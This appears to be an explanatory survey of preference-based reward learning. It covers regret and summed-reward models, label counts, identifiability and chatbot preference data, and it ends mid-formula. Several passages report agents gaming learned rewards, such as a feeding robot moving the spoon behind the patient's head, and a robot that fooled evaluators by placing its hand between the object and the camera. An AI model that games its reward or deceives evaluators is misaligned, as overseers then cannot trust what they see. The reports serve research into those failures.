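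Episodes of varying length cause a more practical problem. Comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, because it cancels out. In the grid example, adding 2 changes the reward from −1 per step to +1. An agent five steps from the goal originally gets −5 by walking straight there and −100 by taking 100 steps. After the change, it gets 5 and 100 for the same routes, so it does best by never reaching the goal, although both reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. Similarly, if a robot dog's training episode ended whenever it fell over, the arbitrary constant could determine whether the robot learned to stay up or to fall as soon as possible.

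If every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every trajectory and does no harm. The paper suggests that this may be partly why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, usually fix the length. Fixing it also makes it safe to shift the mean of the rewards to zero, as Christiano and colleagues did. In the paper's tests on grids where episodes varied in length, summed reward performed catastrophically without a stopgap for the missing constant. The regret model doesn't need a stopgap, because a constant that changes the best actions also changes the regrets.

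The remaining setting is one-step segments with an unknown discount factor, which determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. A single step contains no later rewards, so the answers to comparisons are the same for a patient agent and an impatient one, even where the two should behave differently.

### How people chose in a delivery game

The same researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find out which model describes real people better. The participants judged the movements of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Each move subtracted 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, coins added 1, and roadblocks subtracted 1. Reaching the destination added 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either ended the episode. The researchers explained the points as dollars and let people drive the van themselves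 before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

On held-out answers, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Guessing gives 0.69. Regret was clearly the better description, but a loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving each person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, so much of what people did remained unexplained. When pairs had the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the segment that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started. This supports the regret model, which includes that change in position, unlike the summed-reward model.

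The researchers then learned reward functions from parts of the data. With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced a nearly optimal policy for the van. With between 18 and 90 answers, the regret model did so more often than the summed-reward model. A better model of how people choose can therefore reduce the number of answers needed, at least in a game like this one. The comparison favoured the summed-reward model in one respect, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers specifically to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model led to policies worse than moving at random.

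It is harder to say how far this carries over to a robot dog. The participants had learned the reward function in dollars beforehand, whereas an owner judging a gait has no such figures. Computing regret also requires $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for each candidate reward function, which in principle means solving the task again after every update. The researchers avoided this by approximating the values from a set of policies prepared in advance, which is much easier on a grid of 100 cells than for a robot with twelve motors.

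### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

A mismatch between people and the model can also be reduced by changing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, without changing the goal itself. They used the delivery game again and checked whether a model predicted people's answers better after an intervention than in a control group.

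| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the summed reward or regret of each segment | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it in one game and asking about another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

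Showing people the figures requires already knowing the reward function, so that experiment mainly shows that people can be influenced. Teaching is more practical, but the regret lesson did not carry over to a new game about a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired by then, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. The regret lesson also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than the answers of people trained to use summed reward fitted summed reward.

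In the rewording experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would judge by where the van ended up. The only significant shift was towards regret. Wording can affect the labels in ways researchers don't foresee, although groups of nine or ten people are too small to measure the effect well.

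Most interventions also led to better reward functions. The exception was teaching people to calculate summed reward within the same game. Their answers fitted the summed-reward model much better than the control group's, but the reward functions learned from them were worse. The researchers attribute this to the identification problems described above.

### Training a policy without a reward function

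Fitting summed reward often works well in practice, which is puzzling if people choose by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. The algorithm looks for a number per step whose sum predicts the answers. If people choose by regret, that number is the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s),$$

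and the algorithm mistakes it for the reward. The advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for all others. An agent that treats it as a reward can therefore get a total of at most 0, and only by choosing the best action every time. It learns the right behaviour from the wrong function. It may even learn faster, since the number it receives at each step already shows whether the action was a good one.

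The argument requires the best action in every state to score exactly 0, but a fitted function will be slightly off. Knox and colleagues show that the damage from this error depends on loops, in which the agent returns to a state it has already visited. If the scores around a loop add up to more than 0, the agent can gain by repeating it forever. They recommend the simpler approach of skipping reinforcement learning and using the fitted function to pick the action with the highest advantage in each state.

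*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) removes the separate advantage function as well. The method builds on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The best policy $\pi^*$ in that setting satisfies

$$A^*(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The better an action is, the more often the policy chooses it. Substituting this into the regret model, and leaving out any discount for later steps, gives

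$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t^A \mid s_t^A) - \sum_t \log \pi(a_t^B \mid s_t^B)\right]}}.$$

The policy is now the only unknown, and the algorithm can fit it to the labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. Each update makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely relative to those in the other segment. The arbitrary constant disappears because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1.

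*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a later version that replaces $\log \pi^*$ with $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so that the advantage measures how far the policy departs from a reference policy. Both versions avoid the computationally intensive calculation of $V^*$ and the trial-and-error training that follows it. However, neither produces a reward model, which could score new behaviour without further help from people.

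### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Researchers who keep the reward function need to know how much they can learn about it from people's answers. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked this out for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply from people who behave exactly as the algorithm expects. The noisy comparisons in the table follow the Bradley-Terry model with summed reward and a known noise level.

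| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of segments of all lengths | The reward for steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping, and the reward for steps the agent can never reach |
| Error-free comparisons of segments of all lengths | At least the scale of the rewards; in some environments, any distortion that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero |
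| Demonstrations by an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states it visits |

Potential shaping gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For example, a robot might earn points for raising its body and lose them for lowering it. Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state. If all starting states have the same potential, comparing whole trajectories cannot reveal the change. The change is harmless in itself because it never alters which policy is optimal.

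Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons of segments determine the reward almost completely, because they allow segments of unequal length, and even a comparison between one step and no steps at all. A person who can say whether a step is better than nothing reveals whether its reward is above or below zero. Ordinary queries show two clips of equal length, so they don't provide this information, and the constant remains unknown. The researchers leave it to future work to determine exactly what else remains unknown when the lengths are restricted.

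Noisy answers are more informative than error-free ones because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two rewards are. This works only if the mistakes follow the assumed curve. Christiano and colleagues had to add a 10% chance of a random answer to the model, so the curve's exact shape is an unreliable basis for measuring rewards. The order of the rewards is more reliable, but it may not determine the best action when outcomes depend on chance, as the gamble above shows.

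Most of the remaining ambiguity in the reward is harmless while an agent stays in one environment, but it can matter when the agent moves to another. Skalse and colleagues consider reward functions that depend on the state an action leads to. They prove that a perfect fit to demonstrations may give no information about the right reward wherever actions have different results in the new environment. The same applies to any data that one could calculate from $Q^*$, including regret. If people compare trajectories by regret, their answers therefore identify the best behaviour on the floor where the robot trained, but not necessarily on another floor.

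All these results also assume that a single number captures how good a trajectory is. An owner who wants the robot to be both quick and quiet may find one clip quicker and the other quieter. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people call such a pair incomparable and fit a separate reward for each objective. In their model, unlimited answers always determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also determine the individual objectives, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. The "can't tell" answers that Christiano and colleagues discarded may therefore contain information about conflicting goals, but the answers alone aren't always enough to identify those goals.

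### Comparisons and demonstrations

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly different kinds of feedback narrow down a linear reward function. It assumes that people make no mistakes, so each comparison rules out every set of weights that would rank the two trajectories in the opposite order. It measures ambiguity as the volume of the remaining weights.

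With unlimited feedback, comparisons provably leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations. An optimal demonstration shows that a trajectory is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. Comparisons can also rank two poor trajectories, or two that start in different places. But with five queries of each kind on a small grid, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, because one demonstration implies many comparisons, while each answer to a comparison query supplies only one. Someone who can demonstrate the task, unlike the owner of a robot dog, may therefore do better to start with demonstrations.

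The choice of queries also matters. On grids with lava, touching the lava carried by far the largest penalty, but randomly chosen pairs rarely differed in whether the agent touched it. Many answers were therefore uninformative, and random comparisons did worse than letting a person press an emergency stop. When an algorithm chose both the grids and the queries, the learned rewards worked almost perfectly on grids not used in the teaching. However, that algorithm knew the true reward function, which a real learner does not.

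Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if trajectories in another environment differ in new ways. For example, if a robot dog trains where there are no stairs, comparisons from that environment won't establish how it should behave on them.

### Reward functions that fit the labels but fail

Real training sets are finite, and their gaps can be hard to notice. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies reward models that predict new preference labels accurately but produce bad behaviour once an agent maximises them. The paper calls this failure reward misidentification.

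Their three main tasks were simulated. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm. To get varied behaviour, the researchers took a well-trained policy and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. A script then compared every pair of trajectories using the true reward, so every label was correct. The largest training set had 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 labels, far more than a person would provide. The researchers fitted a neural network to the labels and trained an agent on it for a million steps.

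| Task | Accuracy on new pairs (52,326 labels) | Success with 780 labels | Success with 7,140 labels | Success with 52,326 labels | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |

The failed agents had maximised the learned reward successfully, but that reward was wrong. With the largest training set, they earned more learned reward than agents trained on the true reward did. In Reacher, for example, they earned 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the agents trained on the true reward.

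A feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model could predict the labels from the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance, which is never negative. The two rise and fall together while the spoon is in front of the face, but behind the head the signed difference keeps falling as the distance grows, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved away from the mouth.

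In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected its accuracy on ordinary trajectories. But the agent could spin the arm far faster than in any training trajectory, and at those speeds even a small weight produced more reward than touching the target.

Both failures illustrate the coverage problem that Zhu and colleagues described for linear rewards. Accuracy on held-out pairs can't reveal the problem if those pairs come from the same kind of behaviour as the training pairs. In some of Tien and colleagues' experiments, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

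Agents trained with noisy labels did far worse than those trained with error-free labels, even when the scripted teacher made mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. In that case, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong and accuracy stayed high. Adding more labels did not help and seemed to do harm. The theorem on noisy comparisons does not rule this out, because it assumes unlimited answers about every possible segment. A finite set of noisy labels gives a neural network more opportunities to pick up accidental patterns.

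Missing information had an even larger effect. In a version of the feeding task, agents succeeded 97% of the time if the reward model could observe what happened to the food, and 4% of the time if it couldn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food themselves, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but not for carrying out the task. The same problem would arise if a reward model received only images from a robot dog's camera, but the owner was reacting to the sound of its steps.

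On Half-Cheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward models trained on the two larger training sets roughly agreed with the true reward. The failures occurred on tasks where several features matter together or where a feature matters only in some situations.

Tien and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Removing irrelevant inputs.** Without joint angles and speeds, Reacher improved drastically. Feeding did not improve, because the input that misled the network was one that it needed.
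- **Adding a meaningful feature.** Itch scratching improved greatly when the reward model received an input that said whether the robot had completed a scratch. More labels and a larger network had failed to produce that concept from positions and forces.
- **Using a larger network.** This helped steadily only in the feeding task with the largest training set.
- **Penalising unfamiliar behaviour.** The researchers subtracted a penalty when the agent strayed from the kind of behaviour in the training data. The agent learned to exploit the penalty as well, and performance fell further.

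The first two remedies depend on a person who knows which features matter. Asking people why they chose as they did might supply that knowledge. The alternative is to keep collecting comparisons as the agent learns, so that someone sees the spoon go behind the patient's head and marks it as worse. Christiano and colleagues saw an agent fail at Pong when they collected all the labels at the start, and Tien and colleagues describe repeated querying as a promising way to separate the features that matter from those that are merely correlated with them. Repeated querying corrects mistakes that the agent has already begun to make, and each correction requires more labels.

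## How many labels has the method needed in experiments?

Christiano and colleagues tested their algorithm on eight simulated robot tasks, seven Atari games and three behaviours for which no reward function existed. People gave between 700 and 5,500 labels per task. The robot tasks and the games had a reward function, but the researchers hid it from the agent and used it only to measure the results. They also removed indirect hints about the reward. A simulated episode usually ends when the robot falls over, which gives away part of the goal, so they let episodes continue after a fall and changed the hidden reward to penalise falling. In the games, they covered the score with a black background.

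### Eight simulated robots

In five of the robot tasks, robots with different bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant", had to move to the right. In the others, an arm had to reach a target or a cart had to balance one or two poles. For each task, people answered 700 queries about 1.5-second clips. The researchers compared the resulting agents with agents trained on the true reward, and with agents that learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a script that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

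With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks, although learning was less stable. With 1,400 scripted labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that is usually followed by high reward.

Human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, depending on the task. At worst, 700 human labels were as useful as about 350 scripted ones. The exception was the ant task, where human labels worked significantly better than scripted ones. The labelers were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this guided the agent better than the true reward's bonus for staying upright.

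The well-known figure of 700 labels rests on limited evidence. Each result from human labels comes from a single run, while the results from scripted labels are averages of five. One of the researchers labelled two of the tasks, the arm and the running "cheetah", because time was short. Contractors who knew neither the simulations nor the algorithm labelled the other six.

The contractors also had precise instructions. For the hopper, they had to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right or, if the two were roughly tied, the one whose centre was higher. They were told to judge only what they saw in the clip, which means choosing by summed reward and not by regret. The robot tasks therefore show that comparisons can replace a formula when somebody has already put the goal into words, but they give little evidence about tacit goals.

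### Seven Atari games

For each game, people gave 5,500 labels on 1.7-second clips, after playing the game themselves for five minutes. The clips add up to 275,000 steps, about 0.6% of the 50 million that an agent played in training. The table lists what people had to look for and how well agents did with a scripted teacher.

| Game | Goal in the instructions | Result with scripted labels |
|---|---|---|
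| BeamRider | Shoot enemy ships without getting shot | Equal or close to training on the true reward with 3,300 labels |
| Pong | Get the ball past the opponent's paddle | Equal or close to training on the true reward with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest | Shoot fish and submarines, pick up divers, don't run out of air | Eventually close, but slower |
| Qbert | Change the colour of blocks, avoid enemies and edges | Eventually close, but slower |
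| Space Invaders | Shoot enemy ships without getting shot | Never equal, but often past the first level |
| Breakout | Break blocks and keep the ball in play | Never equal; a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Pass other cars | Poor, as with the true reward |

In most of the games, human labels worked as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse. They often worked about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. At that ratio, 5,500 human labels were equivalent to about 3,300 scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference: people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run disagreed, and they labeled at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow part of the game.

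Two games did not fit this pattern. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, the agent did better with human labels than with the true reward. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from, but people gave it credit for any progress towards passing.

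### Behaviours without a reward function

No score existed for the three new behaviours, so they are closer to the case of someone who wants a robot dog to walk naturally. The hopper learned to do backflips from 900 labels, and the cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800. Each set took less than an hour to give. In Enduro, about 1,300 labels taught an agent to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave all these labels themselves and judged the results by watching videos.

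OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the backflip learned from labels with one trained on a hand-written reward function. Writing that function took the researchers two hours, about twice as long as labelling, and the backflip it produced was "a lot less elegant". The one-line formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends mostly on height. People can therefore write down a reward for a backflip, but comparing clips conveyed the goal faster and, in the researchers' opinion, better.

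Nor was 900 a minimum, since Lee and colleagues later taught the same robot a backflip with 50 queries.

### Time and money

The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average, so each task took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated the labour for an Atari game at about \$36, or five hours at the US minimum wage. Computing cost about \$25, for roughly a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor. Since the two costs were already similar, they argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

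That argument works when anyone can do the labelling. Contractors can judge whether a spaceship got shot, but only the owner of a robot dog knows which gait they like, and most owners would lose patience with five hours of clips however well they were paid. The estimate also covers a single run, and developing an algorithm takes many. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most research on human preferences in robotics still uses a known reward function instead of people, because of the cost.

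### Which parts of the procedure saved labels

To find out which parts of the algorithm mattered, Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments, changing one part at a time. A scripted teacher provided 700 labels for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game.

The algorithm normally chose the clips on which its three reward models disagreed most. In some tasks, choosing clips at random worked better, even though it should have wasted labels. The researchers call their selection method a crude approximation, because disagreement does not measure how much a label would improve the agent.

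Replacing clips with single frames hurt performance much more. In the robot tasks, matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. The reward model learned more per label from longer clips, but less per frame. People save little time on very short clips because they first need a moment to understand what they are looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range, which were one to two seconds long.

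In another test, the scripted teacher reported the exact summed reward of each clip instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, even though an exact score contains more information. The script made no errors, so the inconsistency that Shah and colleagues found in people's scores cannot explain this result. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the scale of the rewards, which varied so much that the numbers were hard to predict. In the games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, the better method depended on the game.

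Finally, they collected all the labels before training began, which produced the endless rallies in Pong. The early clips showed only clumsy play, so the reward models learned only part of the true reward, such as not losing points. These runs had 5,000 labels per game, whereas 3,300 labels spread over training were enough to match or nearly match the true reward in Pong. The number of labels a task needs therefore depends on when people give them.

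### Human and scripted labels since 2017

More recent experiments also find a modest average gap in scores between human and scripted labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents with both kinds of label on seven sets of recorded robot behaviour. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. Four people from outside robotics labelled the object-handling tasks, where the two scores were never more than two points apart. The largest drop, from 108.1 to 90.8, was on one set of recordings of a two-legged walker.

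In many studies, however, the "humans" are the researchers. For *LEMUR* (2026), two researchers each gave 200 labels in under 30 minutes on the same simulated cheetah. One preferred fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement, and the separate agents trained on their labels moved differently. *LEMUR* describes this as a demonstration that the method is feasible, not a measurement of how non-experts would do. People who know the algorithm may give more consistent answers than ordinary users, so the label counts from these studies are probably lower than ordinary users would need.

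The labelling screen can also blur the line between human and scripted labels. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's true summed reward above the video, as a guide for close calls. In those cases, most of them still chose the clip with the lower reward, because a clip can score well and look clumsy. A scripted teacher would have chosen the other clip. Experiments with scripted teachers measure how many labels it takes to recover a known formula, and learning what a person actually likes could take more or fewer.

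People can also make mistakes that more labels of the same kind will not correct. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the evaluators until the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

### Language models

The same method trains chatbots, but with many more labels. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used for robots, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the whole answer is the trajectory. The reward model usually gives one number to the full answer instead of a reward to each step (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that $r(x, y)$, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$,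 replaces the summed reward of a clip.

This arrangement avoids two of the problems with short robot clips. The summed-reward and regret models make the same predictions if the exchange ends with the answer, because both answers are complete and start from the same prompt, and adding a token to a text has a predictable result. An arbitrary constant in the reward also does no harm, because the model adds it once per answer, regardless of length.

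An early application was by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They showed people four answers at a time, to make better use of the effort of reading the prompt, and extended the formula accordingly:

$$P(\text{person picks } y_b) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}.$$

A choice among four carries up to two bits, twice as much as a choice between two. Researchers used 5,000 such choices to train a model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Using 20,000 choices made almost no difference. They collected 60,000 choices for summarising articles, and the models mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the articles. They suspect that some labellers checked for copied text as a quick way to tell whether a summary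 was accurate.

Judging text was also less clear-cut than judging whether a robot had moved to the right, and a reward model needs more labels when the labels are noisier. On questions with four options, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers on 38% of the questions about cheerfulness and 46% of those about summaries.

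Each of those reward models covered one narrow task. A chatbot's reward model has to score replies to coding problems, science questions and small talk, in many languages. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 40,476 pairs of answers for this, covering 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages besides English. Three to five people judged each pair, for a total of at least 120,000 judgements from more than 6,400 people. Some of the work required a relevant degree or experience as a software engineer.

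The number of labels needed grows again if the data must reflect differences between people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports 233,319 comparisons collected from people in five countries. It found that the answers offered for comparison are often too similar to reveal what people disagree about, however many labels one collects. Asking one model for four answers representing diverse values helped more than drawing answers from 21 models.

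Still larger datasets rely mainly on AI models for the labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million pairs, selected from 40 million with the help of a much smaller set of human judgements. Selection mattered more than volume, since in an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unselected pairs produced no improvement over the initial reward model.

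Preference data on this scale is expensive. Lambert gives about \$500,000 over six weeks as an example of a smaller contract with a data company, whereas the labels for an Atari game cost \$36 in 2017. Developers rarely publish such data, and it is unknown how much of the labelling for the latest models is done by people.

### What "hundreds of labels" refers to

The label counts for robots and chatbots aren't directly comparable, because each robot count covers only one task. In 2017, the 700 to 1,300 labels for a robot or a new behaviour trained a reward model for that task alone. The 900 labels for the backflip, for example, did not help teach the cheetah to run on one leg. A chatbot developer pays for labels once, and the resulting reward model serves millions of prompts and users, who don't have to label anything themselves.

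Each set of labels also reflected one idea of what was good, which came from either a researcher or written instructions. The two teachers in *LEMUR* wanted different gaits from the same robot, so neither could have used the other's 200 answers in place of their own.

The reward model also started with random weights, so it had to learn from the labels alone that a fallen robot differs in an important way from a standing one, which every labeller already knew. Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model on a language model that had already learned a great deal about text. Prior knowledge can also greatly reduce the number of labels needed for movement tasks. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (2022) reports that once a model had learned concepts such as softness of movement, users needed only about ten rounds of feedback, less than a tenth of what ordinary preference learning required.

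The owner of a robot dog would need between 35 minutes and an hour to make 700 comparisons at 3 to 5 seconds each. Those comparisons would teach the robot only one way of walking, and teaching it to trot or climb stairs would require a new set.

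## Why are so many labels needed?

A preference label carries little information, and even less when the algorithm could have predicted the answer. The label also doesn't show which moment in a clip determined the preference, and it may concern behaviour the robot no longer produces. These problems make each other worse, so the 700 labels used for a 2017 robot task can't be divided neatly among them. Only the limit on information applies to every two-way answer, whatever the algorithm. Any label on a whole clip, including a numerical score, makes it hard to tell which step mattered. Predictable and outdated queries depend on which clips the algorithm shows and when.

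### One bit per answer

An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of reward functions still in the running. Mistakes reduce this. If a share $e$ of the answers are wrong at random, each label carries at most

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1 - e)\log_2(1 - e)$$

bits. At $e = 0.05$ that is 0.71 bits. The allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues made implies this error rate for even the clearest pairs.

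Suppose ten weights, each at one of ten levels, describe what the robot dog's owner prefers. Identifying one of the $10^{10}$ combinations takes $\log_2 10^{10} \approx 33.2$ bits. Each label gives at most one bit, so the owner must give at least 34 labels if every answer is correct. The minimum rises to 47 if 5% of the answers are wrong, 63 if 10% are wrong, and 177 if 25% are wrong. If all combinations are equally likely at the start, no algorithm can reliably identify the right one with fewer labels, even if it bases each query on all the earlier answers.

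Forty-seven labels is far below 700, but the minimum depends on how much information about the reward must come from the labels. For example, suppose a simulated robot has 11 sensor readings and 3 motor commands, and the algorithm starts only with the assumption that the reward is a quadratic formula in these 14 numbers. The formula has 119 coefficients besides the constant. Setting each coefficient to one of ten levels takes 395 bits, which requires at least 554 labels if 5% of them are wrong. An algorithm that started with a prior that most coefficients are probably zero could need far fewer.

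The information limit can also account for only a small part of the labels used. Lee and colleagues needed 50 labels for a backflip, and those labels can carry at most 50 bits. If their backflip is comparable with the one from 2017, most of the 900 labels used then were needed for some other reason.

The one-bit limit applies only to comparisons with two possible answers. Drago and colleagues allow four, including "equal" and "incomparable", so each label could carry up to two bits.

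### Predictable answers

With a linear reward, an owner who makes no mistakes prefers segment $A$ to segment $B$ when

$$w \cdot (\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)) > 0.$$

Each possible set of weights is a point in space. The weights for which the two segments tie form a flat surface through the origin, and the owner's answer removes all the points on one side of it.

Suppose the owner likes distance and considers each hard footfall as bad as losing $c$ units of distance. If the owner chooses a clip with 2 units of distance and 1 footfall over one with 3 units and 4 footfalls, then $2 - c > 3 - 4c$, so $c$ must be above ⅓. If the owner then chooses 2 units and 1 footfall over 5 units and 3 footfalls, $c$ must be above 1.5. But a clip with 3 units and 1 footfall beats one with 2 units and 4 footfalls at any positive $c$, so that comparison doesn't narrow the range further.

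Random queries can require many more labels than well-chosen ones, even with only two weights. Error-free answers depend only on the direction of the weights, so the possibilities form a circle of 360 degrees, and each query cuts the circle with a line through its centre. If every line bisects the remaining arc, nine queries narrow it to less than one degree. If the lines point in random directions, the arc left after $n$ queries averages $360/(n + 1)$ degrees, so the same precision takes about 360 queries. Random queries become less useful as the arc shrinks because fewer lines cross it, and at one degree only about one in 180 does.

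Mistakes change the calculation because an answer no longer rules out any weights completely. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes choosing the query with the highest mutual information between the answer and the weights. Mutual information here is the uncertainty about the answer minus the part caused by the person's inconsistency. The table gives the mutual information when 5% of answers are wrong, and the minimum number of labels the ten-weight example would need if every query provided that much information.

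| Share of plausible reward functions that favour $A$ | Bits per label | Labels for 33.2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 47 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 60 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 112 |
| 99% | 0.04 | about 900 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

A pair can be just as useless if the owner is indifferent between its two trajectories. If every plausible reward function gives each trajectory a 50% chance of being preferred, the owner's answer doesn't help to choose between those functions. The most useful pair is one where the owner has a clear preference that the algorithm cannot yet predict.

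Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, apply the same geometry to neural networks. Their algorithm asks only about pairs on which the remaining reward functions disagree, so every answer removes some of them. If all the answers are correct, the number of labels needed is at most of the order of

$$\zeta\left(d\log\zeta + \log\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\delta}\right)\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

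Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of the person's answers that the final reward function may predict wrongly, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The VC dimension $d$ measures the reward model's flexibility, and $\zeta$ describes how widely nearly correct reward functions can disagree. Reducing the errors from 10% to 1% takes about as many extra labels as reducing them from 1% to 0.1%. With random queries, each reduction would instead multiply the number of labels by roughly ten.

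This efficiency depends on correct answers. Xie and colleagues prove that a single wrong answer permanently rules out the true reward function. They therefore assume that up to a chosen share of the answers in each batch may be wrong, so each label rules out fewer candidate reward functions.

Predictable queries thus result from how the algorithm chooses them, not from the use of binary labels, and several methods try to choose better ones. The number of labels these methods can save varies by task, as early experiments by Wilson and colleagues showed.

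### Sample complexity for linear rewards

If people answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, precision requires more labels, because people often choose the clip with the lower reward when the two rewards are close. At a reward gap of 0.4, they choose the better clip 60% of the time, so it takes about 67 answers to the same query for the majority to be right with 95% probability. At half that gap, it takes about 270.

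The same quadrupling appears in the general bounds. For linear rewards with $d$ features and a fixed set of $n$ comparisons, Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall, compared with the best possible reward, of less than

$$C\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

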